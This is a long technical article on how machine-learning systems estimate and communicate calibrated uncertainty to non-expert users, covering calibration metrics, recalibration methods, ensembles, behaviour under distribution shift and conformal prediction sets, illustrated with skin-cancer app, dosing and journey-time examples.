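# Communicating Calibrated Uncertainty to Non-Expert Users of Automated Machine-Learning Systems

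## What calibrated uncertainty is and why non-experts need it

An automated system gives calibrated uncertainty when the probabilities attached to its outputs match how often those outputs are right. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70% on a hundred days, rain should fall on about seventy of them. The same standard applies to machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from examples and now supply predictions, answers and warnings to the general public. Many of the people who receive these outputs are lay users, who rely on them without expertise in machine learning or in the subject at hand. Work on the problem includes both the statistics of estimating how likely an output is to be wrong and the psychology of how people interpret and act on that estimate.

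Non-expert users of these systems include someone whose phone app rates a photographed mole low risk, a driver supervising a car that steers and brakes for itself but may need a human to take over, and a patient who has missed a tablet and asks a chatbot what dose to take next. The driver can see the road, though not whether the car's software has detected what is on it. The other two have only the output, and may well act on it alone. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*, a 2026 report on a Dutch trial of the app SkinVision, mentions a pilot study of 50 patients who wanted to see a doctor about a skin lesion. Half said they would stay at home if the app rated the lesion low risk.

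An expert can judge a model's output using their own knowledge as well as the model's uncertainty reading. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical military analyst whose software identifies enemy vehicles in camera images. In one case, the software's explanation highlights the vehicle's camouflage, and the analyst discounts the identification because they know that camouflage does not depend on the type of vehicle. Then the enemy introduces a new camouflage pattern that the analyst has never heard of and that was not in the training images. The analyst's knowledge no longer helps, and only a high uncertainty reading from the model gives any warning. Lay users almost always lack the knowledge to check the output, so they depend on the uncertainty reading in the same way.

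UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, made dosing errors for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. A patient who got the same dose from a chatbot would lack the knowledge of the normal range that lets a pharmacist check it.

Expertise is still an imperfect safeguard against a system's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians made 736 decisions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected 110 mistakes, but they also abandoned 23 correct answers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that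 experts and people with more self-confidence were less prone to follow incorrect advice. An earlier version, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, is more cautious. Of eleven studies of how expertise affected clinicians' actions, four found that experts went along with the AI less often than novices, and seven found no clear relationship. Those studies compare more and less experienced clinicians, and patients have much less expertise than either group. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), members of the British public worked through medical scenarios with chatbots that are now old. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those the users finally listed, so the users did little to separate correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

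### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own output being correct. It is easy to confuse with the output itself. If a system labels a mole "low risk", its confidence is how likely it considers that label to be correct. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads eye scans for retinal disease. The model gives one scan a 0.1% probability of disease and another 30%. It would label both "not diseased", but with 99.9% confidence for the first patient and 70% for the second. A doctor would probably order further tests only for the second patient.

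A system is calibrated when its confidence matches outcomes, meaning that for every value p, a share p of the outputs with confidence p is correct. Calibration is a property of many outputs, so it can't be checked on a single case. If an app labels a mole with 80% confidence, that label is either right or wrong. Calibration alone does not make a system useful. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, point out that a model which ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency of each outcome is perfectly calibrated but worthless as a predictor. Such a model lacks discrimination, which is the ability to separate correct outputs from wrong ones by their confidence.

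Suppose two systems each name the right skin condition in 800 of 1,000 cases. System A attaches 80% confidence to every answer. System B attaches 95% to 800 answers, of which 760 are right, and 20% to the other 200, of which 40 are right. (A confidence of 20% makes sense only where there are many possible answers; with two, the system would choose the other one.) Both systems are perfectly calibrated. A user of System A has no reason to treat any answer differently, and acts on 200 wrong ones. A user of System B who ignores everything marked 20% gives up 40 right answers and avoids 160 wrong ones, so the error rate among the answers they act on falls from 20% to 5%.

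Three measures put numbers on this. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts outputs into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of outputs in group g and N is the total. The Brier score is the mean of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. System A's score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

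The table adds a System C, which gives the same answers as System B and groups them the same way but shows inflated numbers.

| System | Confidence shown | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 1,000 answers | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% on 800, 20% on 200 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 |
| C | 99% on 800, 90% on 200 | 0.172 | 0.169 | 0.875 |

ECE alone cannot distinguish System A from System B, and AUC alone cannot distinguish System B from System C. System C is the most dangerous for a lay user, because the answers it marks "90%" are wrong four times in five. It is also easier to repair than System A. With enough labelled cases, a developer can learn that "90%" should read "20%" and change the display. Relabelling cannot help System A, because its numbers do not separate right answers from wrong ones.

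A highly accurate and well-calibrated AI has to give quite extreme probabilities, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026). High probabilities are therefore not in themselves a sign of a problem.

### Chance in the world and lack of knowledge

A system's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in what is being predicted, as in a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Tomsett and colleagues apply the distinction to images. Aleatoric uncertainty should be high when a picture resembles the training pictures but lacks the features needed for a clear prediction, and epistemic uncertainty should be high when a picture is unlike anything in the training set.

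Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different remedies. If a harmless mole and an early cancer look the same in a phone photograph, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more phone photographs will not separate them, though a better test such as a biopsy might. If the app was trained on few examples of the user's skin tone, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more examples would help. Bhatt and colleagues note that most machine-learning models capture aleatoric uncertainty and few capture the epistemic kind. Rudner and Toner show why with a program that reads handwritten zip codes. Its scores for the ten digits must sum to one, so it still has to favour some digit when a squashed bug covers the page. It has no "none of the above" option, and developers can hardly train one in because they have no data that represent everything the phrase might cover.

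Epistemic uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, when the cases a system handles in use differ from those used to train or test it. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then used in a Boston winter. The shift is less obvious with skin apps. *From ABCD to AI*, a 2026 review of AI melanoma screening, reports that apps said to detect 95% of melanomas in retrospective trials often struggle to reach 80% when lay people use them. Most of the validation studies relied on well-lit, centred images taken with specialist lenses, whereas people at home take photos in bad light with many different phones. Calibration measured on clinic images may get worse under these conditions, just as accuracy does.

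### The case for showing uncertainty

Bhatt and colleagues argue that transparency should include uncertainty estimates as well as explanations of a model's behaviour, which had been researchers' main focus. A person can understand why a model gave an output and still be unable to judge whether it is wrong, or whether the model has learned enough for the task. An uncertainty estimate gives them direct information about both. The paper's running example is a tool that estimates the chance of breast cancer, for use by doctors, patients and the boards that review doctors' decisions. If the training data include few younger patients, high epistemic uncertainty on their cases can reveal the gap to developers. A doctor who sees the uncertainty can rely on the tool's predictions when it is low and give them less weight when it is high.

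The argument seems stronger for lay users than for the doctors in much of the example. Judging an explanation takes knowledge of the subject, such as the analyst's knowledge of camouflage, but acting on "this answer is probably wrong" takes much less. Bhatt and colleagues caution that estimates must be calibrated first, because a miscalibrated estimate is false information. The aim is appropriate trust, which sometimes means less trust, and they describe the link between uncertainty estimates and trust as relatively unexplored. They also warn that if the tool showed 95% ranges for cancer stage, many healthy patients' ranges would include early-stage disease, and doctors might override the tool every time.

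Rudner and Toner argue on safety grounds that a system able to signal when it is likely to fail would be useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not. A chatbot could show a confidence score beside each answer, and a car could sound an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. These signals matter most for systems with very broad uses, such as chatbots, because people are bound to use them in situations that their training and testing did not cover.

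An uncertainty signal makes a failure harmless only if it comes when the system is about to fail, and many failures happen in unfamiliar conditions, where nobody has been able to test the signal. Rudner and Toner concede that there is no way to verify in advance that a system's uncertainty estimates will be accurate in novel conditions, and they warn that these estimates must not create a false sense of confidence. For example, a wrong dose shown with "97%" beside it may do more harm than a wrong dose shown alone.

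Leaving the number out also affects how users judge an answer. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, a 2026 study, notes that developers can design chatbots to refuse when they are uncertain, so getting an answer at all suggests that it is reliable. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that nobody can detect overconfidence from the output alone, whereas calibrated doubt gives people a chance to notice and correct errors. A general instruction to distrust AI would not solve the problem, because errors run both ways. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, warns that a system can entrench a user's wrong guess by agreeing with it or talk the user out of a right one by disagreeing. It recommends matching expressed confidence to the reliability of the advice.

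### Four links between an estimate and a safe outcome

A system fails safely only if the estimate is valid, the rule for using it is sound, the user understands the display, and the user is able to act. Bhatt and colleagues similarly conclude that estimates should be calibrated, coherently applied and clearly communicated. The ability to act depends on the user's circumstances, and improving the model can't provide it. As a rough illustration, if each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together about 66% of the time. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, therefore has to cover more than the model.

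A decision rule can be wrong even when the probability estimate it uses is valid. Bhatt and colleagues suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability of cancer, reporting "healthy" has an expected loss of 100p and reporting "cancer" has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/101, so the tool should report "cancer" whenever p is above about 1%. A skin app that accurately estimates a 5% probability of cancer but shows "low risk" because 5% is well under half is using the wrong rule. Where no output is safe enough to show, the rule may call for abstention, which means withholding the output.

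Users also fail to make full use of good information. Sayres and Liu (2026), in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, describe a study in which 2,345 lay people looked at skin cases. With ordinary search tools, 8% named the condition correctly, and with an AI tool 23% did. Other participants used the same interface filled with dermatologists' own answers, in effect a flawless AI, and only 36% of them got it right. People using the AI tool were also slightly more likely to choose a less urgent next step than a dermatologist would (30%, against 27% with search). The study tested lists of conditions rather than confidence displays, but there is little reason to expect people to use probabilities better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people checking a language model's answers often treated the displayed uncertainty as a loose cue rather than a calibrated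 measure of reliability.

People also need to be able to act on a warning. An alarm that sounds a second before a collision is correct and clear but useless to the driver. A patient warned about a dose needs to be able to call a pharmacist. Human supervision may also change what people are willing to do. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) presented simulated app results to 879 Dutch adults. The odds of intending to follow the advice were 1.7 times higher when a dermatologist had supervised it, though the moles were hypothetical and the result concerns only intentions.

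### Readiness criteria

Methods of estimating uncertainty differ considerably in what they require and what they provide. We can compare them using seven questions, called the readiness criteria. The criteria of data, access and cost determine whether a developer can use a method at all, and the rest determine whether a lay user should rely on the result.

1. How much labelled data does the method need? Many methods rely on calibration data, labelled cases that developers keep out of training and use to correct or bound the model's uncertainty. For a rare cancer there may be very few.
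2. What access to the model does it require? A company that builds a health service on another firm's chatbot may see only the text that comes back, with no internal scores and no means of retraining.
3. What does it cost to run? An ensemble, which measures uncertainty by how far several separately trained models disagree, multiplies the cost of both training and use.
4. What does it guarantee? Conformal prediction, which produces ranges that contain the true answer at a chosen rate, comes with a mathematical proof. Ensembles often give good estimates in practice, but Rudner and Toner advise against them where a user must be able to trust that the system will reliably flag its own likely failures.
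5. How does it behave under distribution shift? The proof behind conformal prediction assumes that cases in use resemble the earlier ones, and often nobody can detect that they have stopped doing so. The models in an ensemble can all agree on the same wrong answer.
6. Does it hold within groups? A confidence of 80% can be exactly right on average while the system is correct for 90% of older patients and 50% of younger ones, if older patients make up three quarters of the total.
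7. Can lay users understand its output? An engineer can work with a standard deviation across ten models. The driver needs to know whether to take the wheel.

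## Estimating the chance that a prediction is wrong

Most classifiers already produce numbers that look like confidence. The last layer of a neural network gives each possible answer k a raw score z_k, its logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest softmax output usually serves as the confidence. With only two possible answers, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the gap between the two logits. Neither formula ensures that the confidence matches how often the network is right. A model that predicts a quantity, such as a journey time, may give a single figure with no confidence. Developers can correct the scores of a trained model or build models that produce a spread of predictions.

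### Why raw scores miss the mark

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that the accurate image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. Guo and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to training that minimises the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in those answers. Its confidence is then too high for new examples, which it gets wrong more often. Late in the training of one network, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log-loss on them got worse. Deeper and wider networks had worse calibration, as did networks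 trained with weaker penalties on large weights, though the researchers do not claim to have shown causation.

These results suggested that better models would be worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 image models and found that this trend had not continued. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were both more accurate and better calibrated than earlier networks. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that a newer generation of networks had too little confidence in its predictions. The network ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of ordinary test images but had an ECE of 0.094 because of this underconfidence. An older vision transformer was right on 81.8%, with an ECE of 0.038. On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks of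 both generations were better calibrated than transformers.

A model's age and accuracy therefore do not reveal which way its scores err, so developers have to measure the error for each model.

### Correcting the scores of a finished model

Recalibration uses calibration data to fit a function that turns a model's raw confidence into corrected confidence, leaving the model itself unchanged. Because it needs no access to the model's inner workings, it applies to any classifier whose output probabilities the developer can see (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *CalArena*).

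Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 lowers the confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The order of the answers doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log-loss on the calibration data, which takes a fraction of a second. Platt scaling, an older method for two-answer problems, uses q = σ(az + b), where a scales the scores and b shifts them.

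Histogram binning does not assume a particular curve. It sorts the calibration cases into bins by raw confidence and replaces each raw value with the share of cases in its bin that turned out positive. Isotonic regression fits a step function and uses the data to set where the steps fall. It chooses the non-decreasing function f that minimises Σ(f(p_i) − y_i)², where p_i is the raw confidence for case i and y_i is its true outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative).

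Adjusting a single temperature parameter can correct some confidences while making others less accurate. For example, a model choosing between two answers might get 70 of 100 predictions right at 90% confidence and 60 of 100 right at 60% confidence. The ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. A confidence of 90% corresponds to a logit gap of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 and 70% to a gap of 0.85, so a temperature of about 2.6 turns 90% into 70%. The same temperature shrinks the gap for the 60% predictions from 0.41 to 0.16, which turns a correct 60% into about 54%. The ECE falls to about 0.03. Fitting the temperature by log-loss would give about 2.4, which leaves both groups slightly wrong, at 71% and 54%.

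Platt scaling applied to the confidence in the chosen answer has a second parameter and fits both groups (a ≈ 0.25, b ≈ 0.31), but it may not fit a third. Binning can correct any number of groups if there is enough data. When 70 of the 100 cases in a bin are right, the sampling error is about nine percentage points either way, so ten bins need 1,000 labelled cases for even that precision. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that a two-parameter method needs less calibration data than binning or isotonic regression. That difference may decide which method to use for a rare cancer, where labelled cases are scarce.

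Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, the simplest method, worked best on images. It reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, while histogram binning reduced it to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. A version of temperature scaling with thousands of parameters overfitted the calibration data and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Temperature scaling also works for models whose confidence is too low, and Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%.

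Recalibration helps less reliably on tabular data, such as loan applications or medical records. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images. Almost any sensible method helped on images, but no method consistently beat the original scores for older types of tabular model. Smooth curves did better than step functions on both. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared five methods on 21 kinds of tabular classifier. Platt scaling lowered the log-loss in only 49.8% of cases, while beta calibration, a more flexible relative, lowered it in 67.1%. Isotonic regression slightly raised the log-loss on average, and the strongest models seldom gained from any of the five methods. Part of the harm may come from having fewer cases to train on, since recalibration needs some of them, but the study could not separate that effect from the effect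 of the correction itself.

The way software implements a method can also affect its results. In CalArena, Platt scaling on logits ranked among the best methods for questions with two possible answers. The version in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, works on probabilities instead, and it made older tabular models worse.

### Why ECE depends on the bins

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy inside bins, so the result depends on how the researcher sets the bins. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 82% confidence, of which 90 are right, and 100 with 88% confidence, of which 80 are right. Bins five points wide, starting at 80%, keep the two groups separate and give an ECE of 0.08. A single bin from 80% to 90% combines them, so average confidence and accuracy are both 85% and the ECE is zero.

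Narrow bins, by contrast, can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated because each bin holds few cases. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence and each bin holds ten cases, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. With 1,000 cases in each bin, the gap is about 0.01. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of cases, and Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of cases. A difference of a percentage point or two between their figures therefore means little.

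ECE also does not measure discrimination, as Systems A and B in the first section showed. When Manokhin and Grønhaug ranked 21 models on a closely related measure, the rule that always returns the overall frequency of each outcome came first. Berta and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much recalibration lowers the Brier score. Such a correction cannot improve discrimination, so any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration. Binning often made the Brier score worse, although it looked good on ECE. A developer who reports ECE alone can therefore choose a method that makes the probabilities worse.

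### Several predictions in place of one

Recalibration adjusts a number the model already gives, but it adds no information about whether the case at hand resembles the training data. Ensembles and Bayesian methods are meant to supply that information by estimating how much the prediction would change if training had gone slightly differently.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually with the same design, that start from different random weights. For a classification, the developer averages their probabilities. For a quantity, each network i predicts a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² for the noise, and the two sources of uncertainty add up:

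total variance = average of σ_i² + variance of μ_i

The first term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. Suppose five networks predict a journey time of 38, 40, 40, 41 and 41 minutes, each with a noise variance of 4. The total variance is 4 + 1.2 = 5.2, and a 95% range is 40 ± 4.5 minutes. On an unfamiliar route they predict 30, 36, 40, 44 and 50 minutes. The average is still 40, but the total variance is 50.4 and the range is 40 ± 14 minutes.

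Averaging can also hide disagreement. Five networks that all estimate a 68% chance of a condition have the same average as five that estimate 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 30%. The second case calls for much more caution, but users can't distinguish it from the first if the display shows only "68%".

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computing to train and run as one network. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), found that five networks gave most of the benefit, though larger ensembles, of up to 50, did better still. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, argues that much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from the extra computing, and recommends comparing methods that use equal amounts. The 2019 study partly answers this objection, because doubling the width of a single network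 did not improve its calibration on moderately or strongly distorted images.

Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because there is only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version also does this when the trained network makes predictions. The developer runs the same input many times and measures how much the outputs vary. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) used 100 passes for each prediction in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. The time these passes take could matter in a car that must react within a fraction of a second.

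Bayesian neural networks replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Exact calculation is impractical, so developers fit a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for every weight, and draw sample networks from it. Lawal and colleagues again used 100 samples per prediction. A Gaussian process instead treats the unknown function itself as random, and its ranges widen with distance from the training cases. The exact version requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of training cases, so twice the data takes eight times the computation. Approximate versions require less.

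Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, note that deep ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks rely on empirical checks and have no guarantee like the one conformal prediction provides.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates uncertainty with one model and one pass. *From Aleatoric to Epistemic* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) lists this approach among the efficient methods suited to real-time use. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads belief over possible sets of answer probabilities. In the common version, the network assigns each of K answers a non-negative amount of evidence e_k. Each α_k is e_k + 1, and S is the sum of the α_k. The probability of answer k is then α_k / S, and the stated uncertainty is K / S. With two answers and evidence of 7 and 1, the probabilities are 80% and 20% and the uncertainty is 0.2.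 Evidence of 79 and 19 gives the same probabilities with an uncertainty of 0.02.

Training data cannot show which of these two outputs is right. Each case has one label, and both outputs give that label the same probability, so neither fits better. A common training loss, the expected squared error, contains a term p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1) for each answer. This term shrinks as evidence grows, so training pushes the evidence ever higher. Developers add a penalty to hold it down, and the final amount of evidence depends partly on how strong they make the penalty. The uncertainty score therefore does not measure how much the network has learned. It may still be higher for strange inputs than for familiar ones, but a developer has to demonstrate that by testing. The shift benchmarks of Ovadia and colleagues and of Lawal and colleagues do not include evidential networks, so they do not support using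 these networks in changed conditions.

### When conditions change

Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion to images at five strengths, a design that later tests followed. Temperature scaling gave low calibration error on clean images, but the error rose sharply as the distortion grew. Ensembles performed best at the higher strengths. In a separate test with handwritten digits, most methods made confident but wrong predictions on images that contained no digit from the training set.

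*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) confirms the weakness of recalibration in tests of models that classify satellite images. Under fairly heavy cloud, one model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. The developers had chosen the temperature using clear images, which carry no information about cloud. Ensembles reduced the calibration error but did not eliminate it.

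Hekler and colleagues found that at the two highest levels of distortion, every recalibration method left the network EVA worse calibrated than no recalibration. Without recalibration, EVA was underconfident on clean images. Distortion usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so the two errors partly cancelled until recalibration removed the underconfidence.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied real changes, such as a new mammography scanner or patients from another hospital, rather than artificial distortions. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Ensembles of three were better calibrated than single models whichever correction they used. Results on shifted data were best when each member had its own temperature before the predictions were averaged. Adding unrelated pictures of textures,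 about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, helped single models but often hurt ensembles. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated throughout. Better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration in ordinary conditions, so a developer may have to decide which matters more to users.

Models that predict quantities do worse. Lawal and colleagues used each method to produce ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which the range contains the true value. They tested the methods on seven engineering datasets, under a mild and a severe shift from the training data. In the mild shift, the new cases still overlapped the training cases. In the severe shift, the new cases lay beyond the training cases or came from new conditions, such as concrete older than any in the training data or an air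 sensor's first winter.

| Method | Coverage, same conditions | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |

The figures in the first column would satisfy most buyers, but under severe shift the deep ensemble's "95%" ranges missed the true value four times in ten. These ranges were much too narrow, though they tended to be wider where the errors were larger, so they still helped to separate riskier predictions from safer ones. The Gaussian process got its higher figure by giving very wide ranges. In one setting its ranges covered every case but were useless, because they were twice as wide as the whole span of the data.

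Testing before release would not have exposed the problem. On the air-sensor data, the deep ensemble's coverage was at least 93% on held-out hours from before December, but fell to between 77% and 84% in the winter months. Lawal and colleagues also found that improvements from tuning on the original data carried over to mild shift but had almost no relation to results under severe shift.

### Automated model-building tools

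Automated model-building tools try many models on a table of data and return the best one, so their users may never have heard of calibration. The measure used to choose the best model often doesn't account for calibration. For example, Berta and colleagues used TabRepo, a store of results from hundreds of tabular tasks. It selects models that predict one of two answers by their AUC, which does not reflect calibration, as System C in the first section showed.

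CalArena compares correction methods, not the settings of complete tools, so it does not show whether a given tool recalibrates by default. Someone who builds a model with such a tool should treat its probabilities as raw unless recalibration is documented for the installed version. Turning recalibration on does not guarantee better probabilities, since Manokhin and Grønhaug found that it seldom improved those of the strongest tabular models. A user can check the probabilities by setting aside a few hundred labelled cases, picking out those with a confidence near 80%, and counting whether about 80% of those predictions are right. All cases from the same patient should be on the same side of the split, or the result will look too good.

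Tree-based models, which these tools commonly include, can also give ranges that are too narrow when an input falls outside their training data. Lawal and colleagues trained models to predict a building's heating load using data with windows up to a certain size, then tested them on larger windows. A tree-based model has no branch for these larger values, so it makes the same prediction as for the largest windows in its training data. Its ranges don't widen either, and for several tree-based methods they contained the true value in only 2% of cases.

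### How the methods meet the readiness criteria

The table compares the methods on the seven criteria. The "groups" column shows only whether the method itself can treat groups differently, because a later section covers calibration within groups.

| Method | Labelled data | Access | Cost | Guarantee | Shift | Groups | Output for lay users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and Platt scaling | Little | Output probabilities | Almost none | None | Fails without warning | One correction for everyone | A probability |
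| Binning and isotonic regression | Hundreds of cases or more | Output probabilities | Almost none | Accurate only with ample data from the same conditions | Fails without warning | One correction for everyone | A probability, which may jump between steps |
| Deep ensemble | None beyond training, but some for recalibration | Ability to train several models | About five times one model, in training and use | None | Best supported for images; ranges far too narrow under severe shift | Disagreement may flag sparse groups | A probability or range; disagreement needs its own display |
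| Monte Carlo dropout | As for ensembles | Inside of a network with dropout | One training, up to 100 passes per prediction | None | Similar to ensembles for quantities | As for ensembles | As for ensembles |
| Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes | As for ensembles | Control of training | Many samples, or steep growth with data | None in practice | Too narrow, or very wide | As for ensembles | As for ensembles |
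| Evidential network | As for ensembles | Control of training | One pass | None | Not in the benchmarks above | Unclear | A probability and an evidence score with no everyday meaning |

A company that sees only the output probabilities of another firm's model can only recalibrate them. If it has a few hundred labelled cases from its own users, temperature or Platt scaling is a sensible start, provided it improves the Brier score on labelled cases not used for the fitting. If the company sees only the model's text output, none of these methods applies directly.

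A developer who trains image models can do better by using three to five networks, each with its own temperature. Monte Carlo dropout is a reasonable substitute when training several networks takes too much compute and slower predictions do no harm. Evidential networks are hard to justify for lay users because their main attraction is a number that the data do not determine.

None of these methods is enough on its own for a driver or a patient in unfamiliar conditions. The estimate also needs a check that the case falls within the conditions the developer tested, and new labelled cases after release to show when the old correction has stopped working.

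## Prediction sets and ranges with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer and its confidence score with a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one at a rate the developer chooses. The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, but only on average over many cases, while a patient wants to know about their own case.

### Building a prediction set

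The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained model. Suppose the developer of a skin app has 99 labelled photographs that were not used to train the model, and wants lists that contain the true condition 90% of the time.

1. Score the calibration data. For each photograph, the developer takes the probability p that the model gave to the true condition and computes the score s = 1 − p. A high score means that the model gave the true condition little chance.
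2. Take a quantile. The developer sorts the scores and picks the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. Build the set. For a new photograph, the app scores every condition as if it were the true one and lists those that score 0.85 or less, which are the conditions with a probability of at least 15%.

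With a 15% cutoff, a photograph that the model gives 70% for eczema and 20% for psoriasis produces a list of those two conditions. A photograph with 94% for eczema produces a list of one, and a photograph with 30%, 26%, 22%, 12% and 10% produces a list of three. Sometimes no condition reaches 15% and the list is empty. An empty list can't contain the true answer, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, suggest letting the person choose from all the options in that case. That may suit an expert, but a patient would be better off with a referral.

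The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. If someone shuffled the 99 calibration photographs together with the new one, nothing about their scores would reveal which was new. Dietterich (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, gives a short version of the argument. Add the score of the new photograph's true condition to the other 99 and rank all 100. The new score is equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the 90th smallest of them and the true condition is on the list. In symbols, where C(X) is the set for a case with features X and Y is the true answer:

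P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate. A poor model reaches the same coverage with longer lists, and an app that always listed every condition would have 100% coverage but be useless. Developers therefore compare methods by the length of their lists at a given coverage. They can also change the score. One popular score adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely answer down to the true one, so that the length of the list matches the difficulty of the case more closely.

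Researchers have long read a larger prediction set as a sign of greater uncertainty, with little theory to support this. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, Zhang and Bates (2026) prove that when extra information makes the sets smaller, the reduction reflects a form of information gain, apart from errors due to the model and to limited calibration data.

### Ranges for numbers

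For a quantity such as a journey time, the simplest method uses the size of the model's error on each calibration example as the score. If the 90th smallest of 99 errors is seven minutes, every range extends seven minutes either side of the prediction. The weakness, as Dietterich points out, is that a trip on a quiet country road gets as wide a range as one through a city centre at rush hour.

Conformalised quantile regression lets the width vary. The developer first trains a model to predict two values for each case, a lower one that 5% of outcomes should fall below and an upper one that 5% should exceed. These estimates have no guarantee, so the developer then measures how far each calibration outcome y falls outside them:

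c = max(lower − y, y − upper)

Suppose the model predicts 34 to 46 minutes for a trip. If the trip takes 49 minutes, c is 3. If it takes 40, c is −6, because the outcome lies six minutes inside the nearer end. The developer sorts the 99 values of c and takes the 90th smallest. If that is 2, the app extends every range by two minutes at both ends, so 34 to 46 becomes 32 to 48, and a less predictable trip's range of 30 to 70 becomes 28 to 72. A negative correction would shorten the ranges. The proof is the same as before, with c as the score.

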